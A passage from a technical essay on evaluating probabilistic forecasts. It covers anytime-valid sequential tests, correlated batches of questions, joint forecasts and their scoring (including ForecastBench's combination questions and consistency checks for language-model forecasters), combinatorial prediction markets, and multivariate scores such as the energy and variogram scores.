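The formula is only a first-order approximation, and it can be inaccurate when horizons overlap. In the three-month example, suppose the correlation between score differences is proportional to the number of months they share, so that it is 2/3 at lag one, 1/3 at lag two and zero after that. Then V/γ₀ = 1 + 2(2/3 + 1/3) = 3, and the effective size is n/3. Putting a = 2/3 into the first-order formula would give n/5, which is too low.

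### Checking the results as they arrive

The Diebold–Mariano test and the intervals of Lai and colleagues both assume that the analyst fixed the number of questions in advance. But forecasting questions resolve one by one, and an analyst may be tempted to stop as soon as the forecaster they favour is significantly ahead. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a t-test on 600 questions with earlier checks for significance after 150, 300 and 450. When the forecasters were equally good, the test gave false alarms 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

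Their alternative is the e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like a bet against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a forecaster who always says 0.5 is at least as good, by Brier score, as one who always says 0.7. That is true if the chance of the event is 0.6 or less. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 each time the event happens and by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 each time it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the analyst can check it after every question and reject the hypothesis once it reaches 20. If the chance of the event is really 0.7, reaching 20 takes about 140 questions.

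Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every question. Choe and Ramdas point out that rejecting this hypothesis may mean little, since it is false even if the other forecaster is only slightly better on Sundays and much worse from Monday to Saturday. They test the average advantage instead, and also provide a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each question. With 95% probability, every interval contains the average conditional advantage up to that point. An evaluator can therefore check the results at any time, stop for any reason or continue for longer than planned.

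The method assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. They can depend on one another or on the forecasts, and their distribution can change partway through. The method needs scores with known limits, which the Brier score has and the log score lacks. Cutting off the log score at some minimum makes it usable but no longer proper. The intervals are also wider. I compared the simplest version with an ordinary 95% interval that assumes the same variance, and it is about 1.55 times as wide even at the sample size for which it is tuned.

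In their largest example, Choe and Ramdas compared betting odds with the forecasts of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score. The analysis treats the games as a sequence, although many overlap. This is probably harmless for baseball, where one game reveals little about another, but it would not be harmless for forecasts of fifty states on election night, because the state results are correlated.

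A long sequence can also contain little evidence. For forecasts of rare extreme losses, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) finds that the effective sample size is the number of losses beyond the forecast level, not the number of days.

Overlapping horizons complicate this approach too, because multiplying all the e-values together is no longer valid. Henzi and Ziegel split forecasts made three steps ahead into three series (1, 4, 7, …; 2, 5, 8, …; and 3, 6, 9, …), so that within each series, each outcome is known before the next forecast is made. They then multiply the e-values within each series and average the three products.

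This makes it harder to detect a real difference. For example, Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods for five-day rain forecasts at Brussels airport, which had Brier scores of 0.161 and 0.171. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0002, but the e-value was only 17, just short of 20. The two tests have different hypotheses, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Choe and Ramdas adapted their own tests to such forecasts but left a tight confidence sequence as an open problem. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), they later showed how to combine evidence from analyses that use different sets of information, which involves scaling down each piece of evidence before averaging.

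### Batches of simultaneous questions

Forecasting tournaments often release questions in batches. If each batch resolves before the next one opens, an analyst can average the score differences within each batch and treat each average as one round. The surprises in these averages are again martingale differences, however strongly the questions within a batch are correlated. The bound behind Choe and Ramdas's confidence sequence holds for any bounded quantity observed in rounds, so it applies to batch averages unchanged.

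When questions resolve together, the sample size is the number of batches. Ten quarterly batches of fifty questions give a sample of only ten, and the simplest confidence sequence then has a margin of about ±0.96 on the difference in Brier score. If the forecasters' probabilities never differ by more than 0.1, their Brier scores can't differ by more than 0.2, and the margin shrinks to ±0.19. That is still much wider than the gaps between the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested, which were all within 0.01 of each other.

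Analysts can do better by making assumptions about the dependence. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* extends the Diebold–Mariano approach to many series observed together, and finds strong dependence across the series in its OECD and IMF comparisons. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) allows for general dependence of this kind when the analyst doesn't know in advance how the series are clustered.

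*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) provides the closest recent tool for monitoring batches. It keeps the usual interval based on clustered standard errors but replaces the critical value, such as 1.96, with one that allows for checking the results repeatedly as new clusters arrive. The method could be applied to score differences by treating each batch as a cluster and using a model that estimates only an average. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it can't be relied on when there are only a handful of batches.

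Other new methods leave the problem open. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides leaderboards that evaluators can check at any time. In simulations with six equally good models, at most 2% of runs produced false statements, whether or not the models' errors were correlated. However, the test items in those simulations were independent. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which gives AI systems betting-market questions in rounds, also calculates its standard errors as if outcomes were independent, and lists thematic clustering as a limitation.

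Paleka and colleagues recommend testing language models on several separate periods of past events, which would supply more batches without years of waiting. The periods must be far enough apart that a single event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, doesn't decide questions in several of them.

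## Asking for and scoring joint forecasts of yes-or-no events

To score forecasters' views about dependence, an evaluator has to ask them for more than a probability for each event. Anna thinks two coins land independently and Boris thinks they always match, but both give the same probability for each coin. More questions about single coins, better standard errors and separate batches all make an average score more trustworthy, but they would not distinguish Anna's view from Boris's.

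### What a forecaster must supply

A complete joint forecast of k yes-or-no events gives a probability to each of the 2^k possible combinations of outcomes. The probabilities must add up to one, so the forecaster chooses 2^k − 1 numbers. That means 3 numbers for two events, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. A million probabilities are too many to enter by hand, so evaluators ask for only some of them, or for assumptions that generate the rest.

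Conditional questions can reduce the number of probabilities a forecaster has to give. For two events, the probability of A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability of B if A doesn't happen determine the whole joint probability table. A complete set of conditionals for k events is no smaller than the table, because the last event needs a probability for every combination of the earlier ones, but a forecaster can give fewer numbers by conditioning every event on a single suspected cause. For example, a forecaster could give the chance that the polls are off in one party's favour, and then two probabilities of that party winning each state, one with the error and one without. Twenty states then need only 41 numbers, provided that the states are independent once the error is known. The forecast misses any other link between the states, such as a regional one. Each conditional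 answer can also be scored only if its condition comes true, so a forecast that depends on a rare event may never be tested.

An evaluator can add questions like "Will A and B both happen?" to a question set and score them like any other yes-or-no question. Twenty events have 190 such pairs. But the probabilities for single events and pairs don't determine the joint probabilities for three or more events. Suppose three coins are rigged so that the number of heads is always odd, with all four such results equally likely. Each coin lands heads half the time and each pair lands heads together a quarter of the time, just as with independent coins. But all three land heads together a quarter of the time, instead of an eighth.

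A forecaster can also run a model thousands of times and submit the simulated scenarios. The estimated probability of any combination of outcomes is the share of runs in which it occurs. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a language-model forecasting agent, instructs the agent to simulate whenever uncertain quantities such as polling error interact, but adds that "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". Simulation estimates rare combinations poorly, because ten thousand runs can cover at most 1% of the combinations of twenty events, and any combination that never occurs in a run gets an estimated probability of zero. The energy and variogram scores avoid this problem by comparing the scenarios directly with the outcome.

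The last option is to ask for a probability distribution over how many of the k events will occur, which takes only k numbers. This shows whether the forecaster expects the events to occur together, but not which events are correlated with each other. Someone who thinks Ohio is correlated with Pennsylvania and Arizona with Nevada can give the same distribution as someone who thinks Ohio is correlated with Arizona and Pennsylvania with Nevada.

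### The joint log score

The joint log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the combination of outcomes that happened. It is strictly proper for the whole table of joint probabilities, as the ordinary log score is for one event. Its negative is the joint log loss.

The chain rule of probability splits any cell of the table into conditional probabilities:

P(y₁, …, y_k) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_k | y₁, …, y_{k−1}).

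Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(y₁, …, y_k) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(y_k | y₁, …, y_{k−1}).

Each term is the ordinary log score on one event for a forecaster who already knows the results of the earlier ones. A joint forecast for an election therefore commits the forecaster, in advance, to a revised probability for each remaining state as the others report. The order of the events doesn't affect the total. The Brier score doesn't split up this way.

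Take two events that each have a probability of 0.5 and that agree (both happen or both fail) with probability 0.8. Clara knows this, so she gives 0.4 to each of the two matching results and 0.1 to each of the two mixed ones. Anna again assumes independence and gives 0.25 to all four. Scored item by item, they are identical, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69 on each event. Their expected joint log losses differ:

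- Clara: −(0.8 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.1) = 1.19
- Anna: −log 0.25 = 1.39

The chain rule locates the difference. The first event costs each of them 0.69. For the second, Clara gives 0.8 to whichever result matches the first, for an expected loss of 0.50, while Anna still says 0.5 and loses 0.69. The gap of 0.19 is the mutual information between the events, defined as

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ],

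where the sum runs over all four combinations. Here it equals 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.19. Mutual information is zero only if the events are independent. In general, it is what a forecaster with correct marginals loses, in expected log score, by assuming independence.

Asking only for the probability of each number of events would have been enough in this case. Clara gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to zero, one and two events, and Anna gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The expected gap is again 0.19, because each of them considers the two mixed results equally likely.

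Exaggerating the dependence can lead to a larger loss than ignoring it. A forecaster who thinks the two events agree with probability 0.98 has an expected loss of 1.49, which is worse than Anna's. Boris's loss is infinite the first time the events disagree.

The joint log score is also noisy. Clara beats Anna by 0.47 when the two events have the same outcome and loses by 0.92 when they don't. The expected gap between them reaches 1.96 times its standard error only after about 32 independent pairs of events. Scoring fifty states jointly on one election night gives only one joint score.

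### ForecastBench's combination questions

*ForecastBench* asked language models joint questions on a large scale in 2024. Half of its 1,000 questions were combinations, each pairing two ordinary questions from the same source, such as one prediction market or one database of armed conflicts. For each pair, a model gave a probability for each of the four possible results. Questions built from databases had eight time horizons, from a week to ten years, so a single pair required 32 probabilities. Combinations accounted for 9,000 of the 11,250 forecasts a model submitted in each round.

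*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reuses these data and scores each combination by its squared error, averaged over the four results. This rule does reward knowledge of dependence. In the two-event example, Clara's expected score is 0.165 and Anna's is 0.1875, where lower is better.

Human forecasters weren't shown the combinations, because the organisers wanted to spend expensive expert time on the standard questions. Instead, the organisers multiplied each group's separate forecasts, which assumes the events are independent. On single questions, the general public scored 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. With the combinations included, the public scored 0.096 and the best model, now GPT-4o, scored 0.130. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, scored 0.076.

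Part of the humans' apparent improvement is arithmetic. Someone who knows nothing scores 0.25 on single questions by saying 0.5, but 0.1875 on combinations by saying 0.25 four times. The models failed to get even this benefit. The leaderboards in the *ForecastBench* slides give the number of forecasts of each kind, which is enough to work out the approximate scores on combinations alone. These are the figures for the database questions, with both models using the same prompt:

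| Forecaster | Single questions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (multiplied) | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public (multiplied) | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |

GPT-4o barely beat always answering 0.25. For both human groups, multiplying their separate answers gave a score about 70% of their score on single questions. If the same ratio held for Claude, multiplying its separate answers would have scored about 0.10 instead of 0.159. This rough estimate suggests that the models failed mostly because they were bad at turning their forecasts for two separate events into four joint probabilities, rather than because they misjudged how the events were correlated.

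The choice of pairs also limited what the test could show about dependence. Two questions picked from a conflict database might concern protests in Niger and riots in the Philippines, which have little to do with each other. If two events each have probability 0.5 and agree with probability 0.55, their correlation is 0.1 and their mutual information is only 0.005. Distinguishing Clara from Anna would then take about 1,500 independent pairs.

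The benchmark appears to have dropped the combinations. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger announced a new version in autumn 2025 with 250 market questions and 250 database questions per round, and no combinations. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, also lists only those two kinds. The announcement doesn't explain the change, but one possible reason is that the new ranking method estimates the difficulty of market questions from market forecasts, which exist for each event but not for the pair. Researchers still use the old data, but Peng and colleagues, for example, combine models' forecasts one sub-question at a time and don't examine dependence.

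### Consistency checks

An evaluator can test some joint forecasts without waiting for any outcome, because the laws of probability rule out certain sets of answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions separately and checked the answers against ten rules. Two of them concern joint events directly:

- **Conjunction.** P(A and B) can't exceed either P(A) or P(B), and can't fall below P(A) + P(B) − 1.
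- **Conditional.** P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(A and B).

Violations can be measured on a common scale by treating the forecasts as prices and calculating how much a trader could win for certain by betting against them. Giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite yields a sure profit of about 0.01, which is the threshold for failure in the following results. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the conditional rule in 41% of cases built from prediction-market questions and 66% of those built from news articles. It broke the conjunction rule less often, in 24% and 23% of cases respectively, but that rule allows a wide range of answers.

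Among the models tested, those that violated the conditional rule more tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. This could be partly because stronger models tend to be better at everything, but errors on a general knowledge test correlated less with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Violations of other rules predicted the Brier score much less well. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, the correlation on news questions was −0.36. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question satisfies that rule but violates the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

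Consistency alone doesn't show who is right, since Anna's, Boris's and Clara's tables all satisfy all ten rules. Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing a model's forecasts with the nearest consistent ones, as determined by the trader's best bets. This made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that GPT-5.1's forecasts were inconsistent even when it could use a search engine. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by a root-mean-square error of about 0.22. The researchers then trained a small language model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. Violations of consistency fell by 82–90%,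 and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The closest consistent answer is 45% for both, but you can't tell from the numbers which forecast was wrong. Making this kind of repair on all the questions removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the trained model. The trained model's gain fell to 2.7% without access to the reasoning. The test included 1,344 database questions, but many were the same question with different resolution dates, so the effective sample was smaller.

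Yuan and colleagues' method handles only opposites, sets of mutually exclusive alternatives, and events where one implies the next, so it does not correct a forecaster who treats a recession and a stock market fall as independent.

### Markets that trade in combinations

Prediction markets can pay traders for knowing how events depend on each other. In an ordinary market, a trader who thinks Ohio and Pennsylvania will vote the same way can't profit from that belief if each state's price is already right. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) uses these two states to explain combinatorial markets, where traders can bet on combinations of outcomes.

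Many such markets use a logarithmic market maker, a program that always offers a price. If a trader moves the probability of a result from p to p′ and that result happens, the trader receives a subsidy multiplied by log p′ − log p, or pays if this amount is negative. The market maker in effect pays the trader by joint log score. If the market starts with Anna's table and a subsidy of $100, Clara can move it to hers. She will win $47 if the events agree and lose $92 if they don't. She expects a profit of $19, which is the mutual information multiplied by the subsidy.

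Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2013) tried this with the public in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Their market covered the 2012 presidential, Senate and governors' races, and users could construct any of millions of predictions. Exact prices were hard to compute because fifty states have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of winners. The exact price of a bet on Ohio is a sum over half of those combinations, and the program would have to update them all after each trade. Their program instead priced small groups of related bets separately, then removed any contradictions it found between the groups. Information about one state could therefore spread to others, though less completely than in an exact market.

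*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* describes a market that uses a Bayesian network, in which each event depends directly on only a few others. If every state depends on at most two earlier ones, fewer than 200 conditional probabilities determine all the quadrillion cells of the joint distribution. Like a human forecaster who takes a shortcut, the market can't express a dependence that its simplified model leaves out.

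### Whether joint questions are worth the trouble

Joint questions take time that forecasters could spend on other events. They also test both knowledge of the world and arithmetic, so a poor score on a combination may come from a lack of either. The *ForecastBench* results look more like bad arithmetic. An evaluator who mainly wants to measure a model's understanding of politics or economics might reasonably prefer more single questions.

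The usual reply is that many decisions, like the choice of two films for one customer, depend on several events at once. Suppose a relief agency has supplies for one flood, and two districts each have a 50% chance of flooding. Anna's forecast gives a 25% chance that both districts will flood and the supplies will run out, while Clara's gives 40%. If the agency only wanted to budget for the average number of floods, the marginal forecasts would be enough, since the expected number is one under both forecasts. Yuan and colleagues make the related point that contradictory probabilities are of little use to someone who has to act on them.

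Better questions can reduce the mixing. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 for P(A), P(B | A) and P(B | not A) produce a valid table, whereas a forecaster who fills in four cells must also make them add up to one. An evaluator can then split the joint log score into the log scores of the two marginal forecasts and a remainder,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ],

where every probability comes from the forecaster's own table. Anna's remainder is always zero. Clara's is 0.47 when the events agree and −0.92 when they don't, with an expected value of 0.19. Reporting it separately shows how much of a forecaster's score came from dependence. Prizes should still go by the total, because a forecaster can raise the expected remainder by lying about the marginals.

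## Scores for many quantities at once

The joint log score works poorly when a forecaster submits simulated scenarios, because the combination that occurs may not be among them. Several other scores measure how close the scenarios come to the outcome, and they also work for quantities such as rainfall at twenty gauges. Each scenario is a vector, or list, with one number per item, and so is the outcome.

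### The energy score

For a single quantity, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term offsets the penalty that the first puts on forecasters who report their uncertainty honestly. Without it, they would get their best expected score by naming a single number. For a yes-or-no event, the CRPS is the Brier score. For other quantities, it is the sum of the Brier scores for the question "will the quantity be at most z?" over all thresholds z.

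The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, replaces these differences with straight-line distances between vectors:

ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β.

The exponent β lies between 0 and 2 and is usually 1. Lower scores are better. The energy score is strictly proper as long as the expected distances are finite. With β = 1, a wrong forecast has a worse expected score than the true distribution by

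E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖,

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the truth. This quantity, the energy distance, is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The forecaster needs to supply only scenarios. With m of them, x₁ to x_m, the estimate is

(1/m) Σ_j ‖x_j − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ_j Σ_k ‖x_j − x_k‖.

Suppose a forecaster submits three scenarios for rain at two gauges, in millimetres: (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). If the outcome is (3, 4), their distances from it are 5, 0 and 5, which average 3.33. The distances between scenarios are 5, 5 and 10, and each appears twice in the double sum, so the second term is 40/18 = 2.22 and the score is 3.33 − 2.22 = 1.11. If the outcome were (3, 0) instead, the score would be 2.96.

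The double sum includes each scenario's zero distance from itself, so the formula scores the three scenarios as if they were the whole forecast. Dividing the sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² gives an estimate of the score of the distribution that produced them. The number of distances grows with the square of m, so Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, suggest saving time by comparing each scenario with only a few others.

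The distance also depends on the units of each component. If one component is a temperature in degrees and another a pressure in pascals, the pressure will determine almost the whole distance. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing each component by a fixed measure of its usual spread, such as its standard deviation in past data.

Clara knows that the two events, which each have a probability of 0.5, agree with probability 0.8. Anna assumes they are independent. Two outcomes are 1 apart if they differ on one event and √2 apart if they differ on both. Two draws from Clara's table differ on one event with probability 0.32 and on both with probability 0.34, so their average distance is 0.801. Her table is correct, so the actual outcome is another draw from it, and her expected score is half of 0.801, or 0.400. Draws from Anna's table are on average 0.854 from any outcome and from each other,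 so she always scores 0.427.

The exponent β controls how much weight the score gives to dependence. Squared distances add up component by component, so at β = 2 the score would be the sum of the two Brier scores, and Clara and Anna would tie. As β approaches 0, only exact matches count, and the score becomes half the sum of the squared errors over the four cells of the table. Up to a constant factor, this is the rule that Peng and colleagues applied to combination questions.

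### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed a score aimed more directly at dependence in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares the observed difference between each pair of components with the difference that the forecast implied:

VS = Σ_{i<j} w_ij ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )².

This version counts each pair once, whereas many published formulas count it twice. The forecaster again only needs to supply scenarios. The evaluator chooses the order p and the weights w_ij. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), a guide to a software package, lists 0.5 and 1 as typical orders and leaves the weights to expert judgment. For example, someone scoring rain forecasts might give more weight to pairs of neighbouring gauges.

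For two yes-or-no events, the difference between the outcomes is either 0 or 1, so p has no effect. The variogram score is then the Brier score for the forecast probability that the events have different results. Clara gives a probability of 0.2 and has an expected score of 0.16. Anna gives 0.5 and scores 0.25.

A third forecaster, David, gives 0.1 to "neither", 0.7 to "both" and 0.1 to each of the mixed results. This is Clara's forecast with a probability of 0.3 moved from "neither" to "both". Like Clara, he gives the events a 20% chance of differing, so his variogram score always equals hers. But he gives each event a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5. His expected energy score is 0.528, which is worse than Clara's 0.400 and Anna's 0.427.

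The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Adding 10 mm to every rainfall scenario in the earlier example doesn't change the variogram score, because the differences stay the same, but it raises the energy score from 1.11 to 11.9 when the outcome is (3, 4). For two yes-or-no events, adding each event's Brier score to the variogram score makes the total strictly proper, because the two marginal probabilities and the probability that the outcomes differ determine the whole table of joint probabilities.

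Suppose three coins are rigged to always show an odd number of heads. Any two of them still behave like independent coins, so the Brier and variogram scores can't distinguish them from three independent coins, but the energy score can. When the coins are rigged, a forecaster who knows it has an expected energy score of 0.530, and one who assumes independence has 0.561.

### Means, covariances and densities

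The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DSS = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises a wide forecast. The second penalises outcomes far from the mean, and the penalty is larger if the deviation goes against the predicted correlations, such as when two quantities that should rise together move in opposite directions. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts with the same mean and covariance, such as the two views of the rigged coins, always tie. An evaluator who estimates Σ from scenarios needs more scenarios than components, because otherwise Σ has no inverse and the score is undefined.

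For continuous quantities, the joint log loss is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's joint density and y is the outcome. For a normal distribution, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice this loss, apart from a constant. The log loss is strictly proper, so it can in principle detect any error, but it requires a density, and a simulator usually produces only scenarios. Ziel and Berk warn that approximating the density from scenarios becomes inefficient in higher dimensions and that the result depends heavily on the method.

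Critics also object that the log score gives no credit for putting high probability near the outcome, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. A few extreme outcomes can also dominate the average log score. Under a normal forecast, the log penalty grows with the square of the error, while the energy score grows roughly in proportion to the error. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) proposes another score for training forecasting models, partly because of this sensitivity to outliers.

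### Scores on sums, thresholds and other transformations

An evaluator can also reduce the vector to a quantity that matters and score that. A flood agency might care about total rainfall over a river basin, and a campaign might care about whether it wins at least ten of twenty seats. The evaluator computes this quantity for every scenario and for the outcome, then scores the rainfall total with the CRPS or the seat threshold with the Brier score.

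Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general method in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*. Any proper score remains proper when the evaluator applies it to a fixed transformation of the outcome, because a forecaster with the correct joint distribution also has the correct distribution for the transformed quantity. A sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is also proper. The variogram score, for example, computes |x_i − x_j|^p for each pair of outcomes, scores the forecast mean of that quantity by squared error, and adds up the results.

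These scores are strictly proper only if the transformations together determine the whole joint distribution. A single sum or threshold doesn't determine it. For example, if a forecast has too much rain at one gauge and too little at another, the errors can cancel out in the total. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that the CRPS of the sum can fail to separate naive forecasts from state-of-the-art ones.

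Pic and colleagues accept this loss because the results are easier to interpret. If one forecast has a better expected squared error than another, its mean is closer to the truth. A better energy score shows only that the forecast is better overall, and the evaluator needs other scores to find out why. Some features, such as the variance, can't have a proper score of their own, although the Dawid–Sebastiani score targets the mean and variance together.

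*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) scores forecasts of wind chill, which depends on both temperature and wind speed. Wind chill is defined only in cold, windy weather, so the evaluation uses only the occasions when such weather occurred and the scenarios that predicted it. This allows a fair comparison of wind chill values, but it ignores whether the forecaster expected such weather.

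### The dispute over the energy score

The energy score is strictly proper, so in expectation it always penalises a forecast that gets the dependence between quantities wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is large enough to matter in practice.

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated two normally distributed quantities on 1,000 occasions, with 1,000 draws from each forecast. They measured the percentage increase in the energy score when the forecast was wrong. Errors in the mean could make the score many times larger, but a forecast correlation of 0.4 when the true correlation was 0.8 raised it by less than 2%.

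Pinson and Tastu also derived the worst case. If two quantities with standard deviation σ are perfectly correlated, the true forecast has an expected energy score of σ√(2/π), or 0.798σ. A forecast with the right means and variances but no correlation scores about 0.857σ, which is only 7.4% higher. The maximum difference grows with the number of quantities but levels off below 15%. They concluded that the energy score may hardly distinguish forecasts that differ only in the dependence between quantities.

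Scheuerer and Hamill reached a similar view when they introduced the variogram score. They compared average scores in simulations with 5 or 15 components and normal or Poisson distributions, and found the variogram score distinctly better at detecting wrong correlations. They confirmed this on wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado. According to Alexander and colleagues, only the variogram score with p = 0.5 ranked the forecasts correctly throughout.

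Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 occasions and 16,384 scenarios per forecast, and found the same small percentages. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. But they also ran a Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error, and the three scores then looked much more alike. When the true correlation was zero, these forecasts gave a test statistic of about 4 or more:

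| Score | Negative forecast correlations | Positive forecast correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Energy | −0.5 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Variogram | −0.5 or below | 0.6 or above |

In this experiment, the energy score was almost as powerful as a score designed for normal distributions. (Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference.)

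The percentages can mislead, as the comparison between Clara and Anna shows. The last column of this table gives the number of independent pairs of events needed for the expected gap between Clara and Anna to reach 1.96 times its standard error.

| Score | Clara | Anna | Increase | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.400 | 0.427 | 7% | 27 |
| Variogram | 0.16 | 0.25 | 56% | 27 |
| Joint log loss | 1.19 | 1.39 | 16% | 32 |
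| Dawid–Sebastiani | −1.22 | −0.77 | not meaningful | 43 |

The percentage increase is eight times as large for the variogram score as for the energy score, but both need the same number of pairs. For any forecast that gives both events a probability of 0.5, the energy score equals 0.354 plus 0.293 times the variogram score. The constant makes the percentage smaller, but it cancels when one forecast's energy score is subtracted from another's. The multiplier shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor, so the number of pairs needed stays the same. Setting β close to 0 would double the energy score's percentage increase to 14% and still require 27 pairs. This linear relation between the two scores is exact only for simple cases like this one, but adding a constant to any score changes the percentage increase without affecting how many pairs are needed.

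Ziel and Berk's other experiments also favoured the energy score. In one, a household uses a burst of electricity for a shower at only one of 6, 7 or 8 o'clock each day. One wrong forecast gives each hour the correct distribution but treats the hours as independent, so it predicts no shower on about 30% of days and three showers on about 4%. Another is a normal distribution with the correct mean and covariance. The energy score gave average test statistics of about 4 to 14 against all the wrong forecasts over only 32 occasions. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores failed to identify some of these forecasts.

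These conditions were favourable because the vectors had only three components and each forecast had 16,384 scenarios. Ziel and Berk found that 16 scenarios were far too few for most comparisons and that several comparisons needed about 1,000. The published weather studies they cite used 8 to 51.

### Realistic models and high dimensions

Alexander and colleagues tested the scores on financial models. They fitted eight models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices. They treated each model in turn as the true one, used it to generate 5,000 outcomes for each date, and counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome.

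When the true model had changing volatilities and correlations, this happened 31–32% of the time for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 39–42% for the energy score and for the variogram score with p = 1, and 50–54% for the variogram score with p = 2. Alexander and colleagues concluded that p = 0.5 generally worked best.

They also computed an average ratio of each model's score to the true model's score, which generalises Pinson and Tastu's measure. It was 1.23 for the energy score, 2.79 for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 5.30 with p = 1 and 78.13 with p = 2. The variogram score with p = 2 looked by far the most sensitive, even though it made the most errors, because a few enormous values had inflated its average.

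This is good evidence for preferring the variogram score with p = 0.5 for financial data, but weaker evidence about dependence, because the competing models differed mainly in their distributions for single assets and most of them used the same type of dependence. The error rate also doesn't measure the size of each win, so a score that ranks the wrong model slightly higher on many outcomes can still rank the right one higher on average.

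Marcotte and colleagues studied 19 kinds of error while varying the number of variables and scenarios. They made each error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time over 30 occasions. The table shows the power of the other scores for four of the errors, using the best number of scenarios and averaging over the number of variables. A useless score would have a power of about 0.05.

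| Error in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Misses correlation among all variables | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Misses correlation within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Misses one component of a mixture | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best on correlations partly because the simulated data were normal. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of occasions to match the log score on missing correlations. Even errors in the mean became hard to detect when there were fewer scenarios than variables. Marcotte and colleagues found that published comparisons of forecasting models often use 5 to 57 occasions and 100 to 1,000 scenarios for hundreds or tens of thousands of variables.

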